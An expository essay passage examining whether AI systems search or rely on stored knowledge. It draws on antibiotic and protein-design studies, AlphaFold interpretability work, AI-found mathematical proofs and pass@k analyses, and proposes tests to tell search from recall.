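Finding a cure takes reasoning from known facts and usually new facts that only experiments can supply. Suppose two compounds look equally good on all the existing evidence, but only one works in patients. A model's weights and input come from that evidence, so they would be the same whichever compound worked, and the model could not reliably name the right one. It would be right half the time at best, or one time in ten if there were ten equally promising compounds.

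This limit applies however the model reaches its answer. A model that compares the compounds in its activations has to score them with its own estimates, which have the same gap as the evidence. Even long written reasoning would not fill that gap.

Biology has many gaps in its theory and data. The AI news outlet Transformer contrasts biology with meteorology, where researchers can describe the atmosphere with equations. Nobody has comparable equations for the human body. Measuring a cell's contents kills it, so a biopsy shows part of a tumour at a single moment and researchers cannot watch the same cells evolve. Some data also take years to collect, such as whether a drug keeps patients in remission for five years.

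The dispute over search is therefore about the narrower question of how a model gets from the available evidence to its best guesses. A related question is how many experiments those guesses save. It is often unclear beforehand whether progress on a disease requires new facts or only better reasoning. Swanson's fish oil proposal followed from published papers, but it took a trial to show which patients benefited.

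### Scoring existing molecules

Some systems choose among existing molecules rather than inventing new ones. A program feeds the molecules to a network one at a time, the network scores each one, and chemists test those with the best scores. Stokes, Yang and colleagues looked for antibiotics this way in *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery* (2020). They tested 2,335 compounds on the bacterium *E. coli* and found 120 that inhibited its growth. They then trained a network to predict this effect from a molecule's atoms and bonds.

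The network scored a library of about 6,000 drugs and drug candidates. The researchers tested 99 of the highest-scoring molecules, and 51 inhibited the bacteria. One of these was halicin, which other scientists had studied as a possible diabetes drug. It stood out because its structure was unlike that of known antibiotics. *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining* explains that older prediction methods often failed on unfamiliar structures. Halicin treated two kinds of bacterial infection in mice, one of them caused by a strain that resists all the usual antibiotics.

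Stokes and colleagues also applied the network to more than 107 million molecules from an online database. They tested 23 of them, and eight killed bacteria or stopped their growth. Nobody knows how many of the untested molecules are also antibiotics.

The network received one molecule per forward pass and returned one score, so it never compared candidates and did not have to search. The candidates came from existing catalogues, and a program outside the network ranked them. During training, the network learned a heuristic that replaced most of the laboratory testing. About 5% of the training compounds inhibited the bacteria, compared with 52% of the high-scoring candidates, although the two libraries also differed in other ways.

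In 2023 researchers in the United States and Canada used a neural network to choose 240 compounds to test against *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a common cause of hospital infections. Nine worked, including abaucin, which controlled wound infections in mice. In 2025 a group at MIT used AI models to generate more than 36 million candidate molecules instead of choosing from a catalogue. The group made 24 of these, and seven killed bacteria.

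### Designing new proteins

Many drugs work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, and some of these drugs are proteins themselves. To design a protein drug, researchers need a shape that fits the target protein and a chain of amino acids that folds into that shape. There are too many possible chains to list, so a design model has to generate candidates.

Chai-2, a model from 2025, designs antibodies for a chosen target. In its developers' tests, more than a tenth of the designs bound to their targets, and about half of the targets had at least one design that bound. The developers suggested that a single 24-well laboratory plate might be enough to find a usable antibody.

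General language models can now do part of this work. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from OpenAI, describes models that design proteins using only reasoning and code, but the laboratory tests also involved specialised models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026), GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins, with the binding site marked on each, and wrote code that generated protein shapes. A specialised model called SolubleMPNN proposed amino acid sequences for the shapes, and other models helped choose which proteins to make. OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 proteins, and 35 (about 11%) bound. Eighteen of those bound the same target, while another target had only one binder.

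The 11% therefore measures a whole pipeline, which generated and chose candidates mostly through written reasoning, code and other programs. It is weak evidence about what GPT-6.2 could produce in a single forward pass.

In a second experiment, GPT-6.2 wrote the sequences itself. Of the 88 new sequences it wrote for known proteins that bind a target called MDM2, 75 bound. Of the 107 it wrote for three new protein shapes, 14 bound. Two sequences for one of the new shapes differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding. OpenAI presents this as evidence that the model was not just recalling proteins. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that some scientists still suspect the model of reproducing training data. Because the three shapes were new, the model probably did not recall complete proteins for them, but it could have combined familiar fragments.

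An experiment at Anthropic shows more of the search around such a model. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) gave two Claude models a written protocol, a computing budget and 16 targets. Claude chose where on each target the protein should attach, ran open-source design programs and ranked 30 designs per target in each campaign. It selected those 30 from a pool that started with at least 350 shapes, because the protocol required at least 50 from each of seven programs. Structure-prediction programs scored the candidates, and Claude put most of the designs it selected through further rounds of improvement.

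One target clumped together in the laboratory and gave no usable results. Of the 1,320 designs for the other 15 targets, 354 (27%) bound. Of the designs Claude had ranked first, 49% bound. Ninety-eight percent of the designs had no close sequence match among the proteins in the main public database of structures. For RBX1, a target from an earlier public competition, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of the competition's 245.

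### How many designs a laboratory has to test

If a fraction *p* of designs bind, and each design succeeds or fails independently, the chance that *n* designs all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To have a 95% chance of at least one binder, a laboratory needs this number to be 0.05 or less. That gives

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

With *p* = 0.11, the answer is 26. The table gives the results for several rates.

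| Share of designs that bind | Designs needed for a 95% chance of at least one binder |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 11% | 26 |
| 27% | 10 |
| 49% | 5 |
| 70% | 3 |

The first row roughly represents earlier work. Shanehsazzadeh notes that early campaigns screened 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find binders. Researchers had already designed those proteins on computers, so a library of random chains would probably do worse.

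If one protein in 10,000 binds, finding a binder is equivalent to halving the options about 13 times. Raising the rate to 11% removes the need for about ten of those halvings and leaves about three for the laboratory. Learning has made the laboratory's search more than a thousand times smaller, but researchers still have to test a couple of dozen proteins.

Extra computation during design can replace part of the laboratory search, further reducing the number of candidates to test. Tamarind Bio's *ESMFold2 and ESM-C* describes small proteins found by searching the internal representations of a structure-prediction model. Generating the candidates took about two days. With more computation, the share that bound reached 70%, although it was 21% for a type of antibody fragment.

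The formula overestimates the chance of success when designs fail for a shared reason. In laboratory tests, none of Claude's 90 designs for a bacterial protein called MBP bound to it. If each had independently had a 27% chance of binding, the chance of 90 failures would have been less than one in a trillion. On another target, TREM2, 72 of 90 designs bound. The prediction programs scored the MBP designs only slightly below designs for targets where many succeeded, so generating more candidates and ranking them by the same scores would probably have produced more failures.

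### From binding to treatment

Binding is an early step towards a medicine. According to Adaptyv, one of the two laboratories that tested Claude's designs, a candidate must then be stable and possible to manufacture, have the intended effect in living cells, work in more realistic models of human biology, and prove safe and effective in animals and people. Claude's designs had passed only the binding test, and nobody had checked what they do in a cell.

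Some other designs have also worked in tests on cells. One of the ESMFold2 antibody fragments attaches to PD-L1, a protein that some cancers use to suppress the immune system, and it relieved that suppression. NVIDIA reports that proteins from its design model Proteina-Complexa blocked a signal involved in muscle wasting. These tests are more relevant to treatment, but a protein that works in a dish can still harm a patient.

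No drug labelled as AI-discovered had reached the market when Transformer surveyed the field, partly because trials take years whatever the source of a drug. Better candidates would make more trials succeed, but each trial would still have to be run.

### New uses for known drugs

A drug that doctors already prescribe has passed safety tests, so a new use for it could reach patients sooner. Language models are suited to finding such uses because much of the evidence is in published papers.

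Google's AI co-scientist, introduced in February 2025, runs instances of a language model in different roles. Some propose hypotheses and others criticise them. A tournament then compares the hypotheses in pairs, and the system revises and combines the better ones. Google's researchers used it to look for treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Its suggestions included three compounds with no earlier laboratory evidence against that disease. One of them, KIRA6, inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. KIRA6 is experimental, so it lacks the safety record of an approved drug.

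Robin, which the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse presented in May 2025, also used experimental results to choose its next candidates. It looked for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. After reading the literature, it proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris, and ranked drugs that might do so. Human researchers tested a selection on cells, and one called Y-27632 did well. Robin analysed the data and proposed more drugs, including ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. Ripasudil worked better than Y-27632, but it was a variation on the same idea, since both drugs block the same family of enzymes.

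These systems generate and evaluate candidates in text that people can read. Robin also fits the claim that each result affects what is worth testing next. Its second list of candidates drew on measurements that did not exist when it wrote the first, so the whole process could not have fitted into one forward pass.

It is harder to say whether the search was necessary. Engineers built the tournaments into both systems, and the extra search in Komissarov's sudoku system made no difference on the easier puzzles. Someone who knew the enzymes well, or a language model, might have named ripasudil at the start. The tournaments also relied only on a language model's evaluations. Laboratory tests were the first independent check, and two of the co-scientist's three new leukaemia suggestions failed them. For both systems, the initial evidence came from cells, and the researchers had not yet tested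 the drugs in patients with these diseases.

### AlphaFold

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold comes closest to producing a complete scientific answer directly. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In a 2020 competition, AlphaFold 2 was far more accurate than earlier programs. According to Transformer, in July 2021 DeepMind released predicted structures for every protein in the human body, after researchers had spent about 50 years working out half of them by hand.

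A protein normally folds into a low-energy shape. In principle, a program could predict this shape by calculating the energy of possible shapes and searching for the one with the lowest energy. That requires an accurate energy function and a way to search an enormous number of shapes.

AlphaFold's network gets help from a separate program, which first searches a database for related proteins, mostly from other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one tends to favour a matching mutation in the other. Positions that change together across the related sequences are therefore probably close together in the structure.

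Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, argued that AlphaFold has learned something like an energy function. On their account, AlphaFold uses the sequences of related proteins to find roughly the right shape, which solves the global search problem. The network's later stages then act as an "unrolled optimizer", improving that shape step by step.

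To test whether AlphaFold could distinguish better structures from worse ones, researchers withheld the related sequences it normally uses and gave it a candidate structure instead. They scored each candidate by combining AlphaFold's confidence in its output with how closely the output matched the candidate. If AlphaFold could make this distinction, better candidates should score higher. Across 133 proteins, each with thousands of candidates, the average rank correlation between the score and the candidates' true quality was 0.925, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Rosetta, an energy function designed by hand, reached 0.760.

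AlphaFold could identify a good structure for these proteins when given one as a candidate, but it usually failed to find one without a candidate or related sequences. Without them, its predictions averaged 0.408 in similarity to the true structures, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and a score above 0.5 usually means the same overall fold.

Roney and Ovchinnikov then added a search of their own. One copy of AlphaFold generated structures, a second scored them, and a program adjusted the first copy's input to raise the score. For 50 of 123 proteins, this improved the similarity by more than 0.1 over an ordinary run without related sequences. The search sometimes got stuck on poor structures, but the improvement suggests that AlphaFold alone does not explore very widely.

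A rival account holds that the network mainly recognises which known type of fold a protein has, then makes small corrections. Khire, Manikandan and colleagues (2026), in *Match and Correct*, point out that both accounts could be true. They examined OpenFold, an open-source version of AlphaFold 2, during a single pass through its 48 main layers. They used probes to read the distances between amino acids from each layer's activations, then rebuilt a rough structure from those distances. The average similarity between the rebuilt structures and the final prediction passed 0.5 by layer 9 and 0.7 by layer 18, and later layers made the distances more accurate.

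The distances were sometimes geometrically impossible, like a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 9. These violations rose and fell twice across the network, so it does not steadily improve one shape. But the experiment could not show whether the network compares rival shapes, because Khire and colleagues trained their probes to read the final structure. A fold that the network computed and then discarded would have appeared only as error. The researchers also left out proteins that OpenFold predicted poorly, where rival folds might be more likely.

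There is better evidence that the network has learned some chemistry. In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) changed the activations of OpenFold and two other structure-prediction networks so that two neighbouring helices appeared to carry opposite electric charges. This could change the region's predicted structure to a hairpin, in which two strands lie side by side. Opposite charges help hold real hairpins together. The intervention worked mainly in the early layers, while information about distances became more important later. A network that only matched proteins to stored folds would be unlikely to respond this way, but a network can use chemistry without comparing candidate structures.

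If Roney and Ovchinnikov are right, much of AlphaFold's search took place before the network ran. Part of that search was evolution, in which mutations arose over hundreds of millions of years and some survived. The surviving mutations appear in related sequences, which a program then finds. The network itself may only refine a structure locally, and it is debatable whether local refinement, like gradient descent, counts as search.

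Training can also replace part of this work. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes ESMFold, which uses a language model trained on protein sequences and does not need to look up related sequences for each new protein. ESMFold has predicted structures for more than 600 million proteins from microbes, many of them little studied. Its weights apparently hold some of the information that AlphaFold gets from the database.

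Protein structure suited this approach unusually well because DeepMind had a large public collection of measured structures to train on, every answer had the same format, and laboratories could check the predictions. As Transformer points out, no comparable collection exists for cancer, a name for more than 200 diseases. A cancer treatment could be anything from a small molecule to living cells, and even a perfect set of protein structures would not explain why a tumour spreads.

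## How AI systems have found mathematical proofs

Missing facts limit every drug model, but in mathematics the axioms and definitions determine what follows from them, so finding a proof doesn't require experiments. A computer can also check a candidate proof quickly and exactly. In principle, a program could list every string of symbols, shortest first, and check each one until it found a proof of a given statement. This would work for any statement that has a proof, but for most interesting theorems it would take far longer than the age of the universe.

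New answers are also easier to identify. The research group Epoch AI built a test from 68 problems that had no known solution in August 2026. A model whose training data ended before then cannot have recalled a solution to any of them, though it may have recalled every idea used in its solution.

### Checking a proof by computer

AI systems write many of their proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the kernel exists in several programming languages because a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. The check works the same way whether a proof came from a person, a long search or a lucky guess. Lean can't determine whether the statement being proved is the one mathematicians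 care about, so people have to confirm that.

### Two counterexamples

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. A rescaled grid gives slightly more, about *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*), where *C* is a constant. This exponent approaches 1 as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount.

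In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, its arrangements have at least *n*^(1 + *δ*) pairs, where *δ* is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that *δ* can be 0.014. Erdős's grid corresponds to a number system called the Gaussian integers, and the model replaced these with more complicated systems that have more symmetries. Number theorists already knew the tools for showing that such systems exist, but were surprised that the tools were useful in geometry. Like Swanson's fish oil proposal, the proof used a connection between two subjects that people had missed, though it needed a much longer derivation.

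OpenAI (2026) describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model that was not "scaffolded to search through proof strategies". It was working through a collection of Erdős problems as part of an evaluation. According to the blog Computational Complexity, one researcher ran the model and two others checked the proof. OpenAI published an abridged version of the written reasoning. An abridged version can show that a model abandoned an approach, but the absence of dead ends would prove little, because the editing may have removed them.

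The Jacobian conjecture concerns formulas that turn several numbers into the same number of new ones. Suppose the formulas are polynomials, and any two different inputs that are close enough together give different outputs. The conjecture said that no two inputs could then share an output, however far apart they were. In July 2026 the AI model Claude Fable helped find a counterexample with three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*:

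- first output: (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- second output: *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- third output: 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second input, the third output is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. A short calculation confirms that nearby inputs never give the same output. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) checked the result in a different proof program, Isabelle.

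The mathematician Terence Tao considered brute force highly unlikely to find the counterexample. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, he counted 1,299 equations that must all hold, while a general polynomial of this degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust, or 360 across the map's three polynomials. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, one polynomial alone would have about 10^57 possibilities.

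Tao's argument rules out trying coefficients blindly, but a search over ideas could be much smaller. In his explanation, the example comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A typical cubic polynomial has three linear factors, so it can be split into such a pair in three ways, and these three pairs give the inputs that share an output. Mathematicians worked out this explanation afterwards, so it doesn't show how Claude reached the formulas.

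Anthropic has not published the model's full reasoning. In *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, a forum user who reproduced the result described hints that helped, including working in three dimensions instead of two and looking for a map that sends three inputs to each output. The user doubted that the model would succeed consistently with only a brief summary of these hints and no good program around it. Each hint rules out a large class of candidates, so a person had already done part of the narrowing in those runs.

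### A record of failed attempts

The most detailed public record of failed attempts comes from a related problem. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that the points where a certain function encoding the prime numbers equals zero all lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Before 2026, mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of the other points. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an unreleased version of Claude raised that lower bound to 67.2%.

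A staff member who was not a mathematician had asked Claude to attempt the whole hypothesis. Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When the staff member told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, other instances of the model that each took on part of the job. Two subagents developed the key ideas, 13 contributed to them, and 30 tried to find new ideas and failed. Another 13 checked the arguments, and the last two helped write the paper. The subagents also ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens in total.

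This is search by every definition discussed earlier, and Claude did it in written text and through an outer loop that it managed itself. The record doesn't show that Claude needed to search so much. The successful argument combines a recent series of papers with one from 2000, and Anthropic's summary describes its central step as a fairly simple inequality. A model with a better sense of which papers to combine might have found the argument sooner.

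In August 2026 OpenAI published ten more results on long-standing open problems, each with the model's narration of its thinking. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the token cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000. At about $200 per problem, the model must have written a great deal before it answered. A narration is weaker evidence about the process than the original reasoning text, and even that text can misrepresent how a model reaches its answer, as the maze networks trained on shuffled records showed.

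### One prompt and many forward passes

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model received most of the problems in a single prompt.

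Even when a person sent only a single prompt, the model ran a separate forward pass for every token of its reasoning and answer. The average result used as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive chatbot service. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, three hours allows 540,000 forward passes in sequence. That is easily enough to try an approach, find that it fails and start another. A service can also run several attempts in parallel and show the user only one. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI's model needed about 88 hours to solve a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

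A single prompt shows that the model had little human help, but not whether it searched. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* mentions summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results.

The release also covered only a fraction of the problems attempted, with about one group of results for every eleven problems, although OpenAI may have left out some correct but minor results. Being able to switch problems after a failure helps someone who wants any new theorem, but a patient needs an answer to one particular problem. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, argued that OpenAI should also publish the problems its model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Such a list would make it easier to see what the solved problems have in common.

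The release included Lean proofs for about 42% of its main results. OpenAI withdrew three of the other manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, and corrected 14 more.

Some of the solved problems may have needed less search than their reputations suggested. Sutherland suggested that experts and students spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, so an easy solution can go unnoticed. Scientific American wrote that one AI proof combined methods people had already tried and got a little more out of them. One of the October results was a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that its proof used many things "that people had toyed with" but had never put together.

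### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, several independent checkers had accepted it, and two programs had confirmed that it proved the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library.

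Alpöge chose the general approach, which is based on a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method relies on polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same point, which have no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. The new proof imitates them with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge credited Claude with this decisive idea. *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (Hindustan Times) credits Claude with several key steps, including working out how long the chain had to be. Keating's first impression was that this proof, unlike the October one, differed completely from earlier work.

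According to the timeline in Alpöge's note, a person and a model worked together for nearly six weeks, from October 6 to November 16. Without a full record of that work, outsiders cannot count the approaches they abandoned. Richard Ngo's list of tasks included the problem among those where he thought the argument for search probably failed, but the proof does not settle whether he was right about it.

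The proof's length is a poor guide to how much computation the discovery required. On November 25, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, compared with 17 million in the original. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the shorter proof passed every check, so most of the original lines were unnecessary. But even the shorter proof is far too long for a model to output in a few forward passes.

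### Systems with a search loop built in

Other AI systems make the search explicit. An early one was FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). They used it to look for large cap sets. A cap set is a set of points on a grid with three positions in each dimension, in which no three points lie on a line, where lines may wrap around the edges. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, and the number of possible sets of points has almost 2,000 digits.

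FunSearch doesn't ask the language model for a set. It works in a loop:

1. The model writes a short function that gives every point a priority.
2. A fixed program adds points in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a line.
3. The size of the resulting set becomes the function's score.
4. High-scoring functions go into the next prompt, and the model writes new variations on them.

After about a million samples from the model, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. The model proposed plausible functions, so the loop could search among short programs instead of sets of points.

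AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, applies the same idea to longer programs. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previous general method. A team of mathematicians later tried it on 67 problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 of them and equalled it for 36. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a member of the team, thought an expert might have achieved any one of these results in a few months.

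Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve with parts removed on two tasks: finding fast ways to multiply tables of numbers and packing as many spheres as possible around a central one. One version always gave the model the original program instead of its own improvements. This version could still generate many candidates, but it did worse than the full system on both tasks. Using only a smaller language model also made the results worse. Feeding improved programs back to the model therefore contributed something beyond repeated sampling, and how much it contributed depended on the quality of the model's proposals.

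These experiments used models from early 2025, and a stronger model may be able to do more of the same work in its written reasoning. Two approaches to Erdős's problems appeared a day apart in May 2026. OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture without a program to guide it through strategies. *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes an agent in which a language model proposes proof strategies and Lean checks the steps. The agent solved nine open Erdős problems.

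### Many attempts at the same problem

The simplest outer loop asks a model the same question several times. Researchers measure the result with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is right. If each answer is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the calculation is the same as for protein designs:

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, this gives 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

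| Chance that one answer is right | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Developers improve reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for correct answers. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether this teaches a model to solve new problems (*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*). They compared trained models with the base models they started from. With one attempt per problem, the trained models solved more problems. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and often overtook them. With 128 attempts per problem on one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights led its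 trained version by about nine percentage points.

Training can make a model's answers more reliable but less varied. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems per attempt. On average, it would solve half a problem with one attempt at each, but almost ten with 100 attempts at each. If training made it always solve six of the problems and never solve the other four, it would solve six with any number of attempts.

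Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly raised the probability of solutions the base model could already produce. Leela's chess network followed a similar pattern when it trained further without tree search. However, Yue and colleagues found that a model could gain new abilities by learning from a stronger model's written solutions.

A model can also reach a right answer by luck. In the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which researchers often use as a test, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. With 1,024 random guesses, the chance of getting a given problem right at least once is about 64%. Yue and colleagues therefore read some of the base models' solutions to the hardest problems, and usually found at least one with valid reasoning. A lucky final answer isn't enough for a complete proof in Lean, because Lean checks every step.

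The main reply to Yue and colleagues is that their training runs were too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. On some of these tasks, the starting model failed however many times they sampled it, while the trained model succeeded consistently. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests where the starting model was already strong, the trained model had little or no advantage when both were given many attempts, much as Yue and colleagues had found.

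The two studies are compatible if short training mainly makes existing solutions more likely, while long training on varied tasks can build new ones from parts. A finite number of samples also can't show that a solution had no chance of appearing. A model that fails 1,000 times might still succeed once in a million attempts, and training could then make that rare success more common.

### Whether a rare answer was already in the model

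If one in a hundred of a model's answers is correct, the model has still done nearly all of the narrowing from possible strings to a solution. A chance above zero isn't enough to count as having the solution, because a program that typed random tokens would also produce every proof eventually. TheSIZE of the chance therefore matters. Picking the correct answer out of a hundred means halving the options between six and seven times. A proof of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 is one of 10^5000 possible strings, and isolating it would take about 16,600 halvings. Many different strings may prove the same theorem, which reduces that number but leaves it far above seven.

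The last few halvings can nevertheless be the difficult part. A randomly chosen token near the start of a proof may commit the model to one approach. A hundred samples may then be attempts at different strategies, only one of which works. In that case, the model supplied the strategies, and the outer loop did the comparison that the model had not done. If the failed samples instead follow the right strategy but contain calculation errors, repeated sampling corrects mistakes without exploring alternatives. Pass@*k* is the same in both cases, so someone has to read the failed answers to determine which case occurred.

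The calculation also depends on someone being able to recognise the correct answer. Lean can reject 99 invalid proofs with little computation, but ruling out as many ineffective drugs may require laboratory work or a trial for each one.

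## Tests that would tell search from stored knowledge

A model that answers in a single forward pass writes out no attempts for researchers to read, so they need tests whose results depend on what happens in the activations. Each of the six tests below should give different results depending on whether the model searches or uses stored knowledge. Stored knowledge can mean that the weights contain either the answer itself or a rule that produces it without comparing candidates. Some of the tests can rule out a stored answer but not a stored rule.

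### More computation and harder problems

A search can examine more candidates if it has more time, so its accuracy should rise with extra computation. It should also take longer when there are more candidates to reject. Recall takes about the same time for every question, and extra time doesn't help if the fact was never stored.

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained two open language models to give the exact formula of a material. The prompt listed the chemical elements, some desired properties and the positions of the atoms, without showing which atom was which. When the researchers let one of the models reason for longer, it got more formulas right. Search would explain this, but so would a long calculation that considers only one option at each step.

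A better test would vary the number of steps and the number of options separately. In one set of problems, the chain of steps gets longer but each step leaves only one option, as with the ball under the cups. In another set, the number of options grows while the chain stays the same length, as in mazes with more dead ends but equally long routes. A model that tries one route after another should do worse as either number grows, while one that just calculates should do worse only on the longer chains.

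A single forward pass doesn't get longer when a problem is harder, so the difficulty shows up as errors. Researchers can still vary the amount of computation by switching off layers or adding tokens that carry no information. The results can mislead because hard problems are often also rare. If a model with fewer layers fails on them, it may have lost access to weakly stored facts rather than the ability to search. The comparison is fair only between problems equally familiar to the model.

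### A new objective in the same domain

John Wentworth suggested that if a trained model contains a general search procedure, engineers could find the part that represents its target and replace it with a target people want. This proposal, known as "retargeting the search", also provides a test. *Searching for Search (old)* lists retargetability among the features of search, because the search algorithm A* can take any start and goal. A model that had only memorised the way to a maze's exit would keep heading to the old location after the exit moved.

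Researchers could ask a chess system to make its opponent capture its queen as early as possible, without first training it on that goal. A tree search would need only a new way of scoring positions, whereas a network that had learned patterns for good moves would probably keep protecting its queen. Training on the new goal could invalidate the test by teaching the system a new rule.

A model can pass this test without searching if its training covered many objectives. Uzunoglu and colleagues' materials model found the right formula within 16 tries for 27.8% of the test materials. This fell to 20.6% when the prompt left out the atoms' positions, and to 13.9% when it also left out the desired properties and gave only the elements. The model evidently used the stated target, but it could have done so by applying a learned rule that maps properties to formulas, without searching. A convincing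 test needs a kind of objective that was absent from training.

A model that does search can also fail the test, because its heuristics may suit only the old goal. Rohin Shah doubted that anyone could easily retarget an adult human, even with the ability to read and edit the person's brain. Wentworth thought it would basically work. He gave the example of a colleague whose job had included tasks as different as building a prototype office, finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. But he added that most people act mostly on stored habits and seldom use this ability to take on new goals, so even a person's result might vary from day to day.

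Changing the whole domain is a worse test for search than changing the objective. Uzunoglu and colleagues found that models they had trained only on DNA sequences did much worse at naming materials. A search procedure would also do badly at this, because it would lack the chemical knowledge needed to evaluate its candidates.

### Rejected candidates in the activations

If a model searched, it must have represented options that it didn't return, and something must have scored them. One of the notes in *Searching for Search (old)* adds that there should be a causal chain from the activations representing a considered state to those representing the chosen action. An experiment could look for all of this in stages:

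1. Train a probe to read rejected candidates and their scores from the activations.
2. Raise the score of one rejected candidate and check whether the model now returns it.
3. Make an equally large but unrelated change to the activations, which should not have this effect.
4. Change a fact in the prompt that matters only for the rejected candidate. Its score should change even if the answer stays the same.

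The first stage, in which several candidate answers are active, is weak evidence of search without the later stages. A model asked for the capital of Australia may have both "Sydney" and "Canberra" active because both words often appear near "Australia". The fourth stage is the most informative, since a model that retrieves its answer is unlikely to work out the consequences of an answer it doesn't give.

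A negative result is only weak evidence, since researchers at first missed the competing routes even in the tiny Sokoban network.

### Problems unlike any in training

A search needs only a way to generate candidates and a way to evaluate them, so it should keep working on unfamiliar problems. Stored knowledge should become less useful as problems differ more from the training examples.

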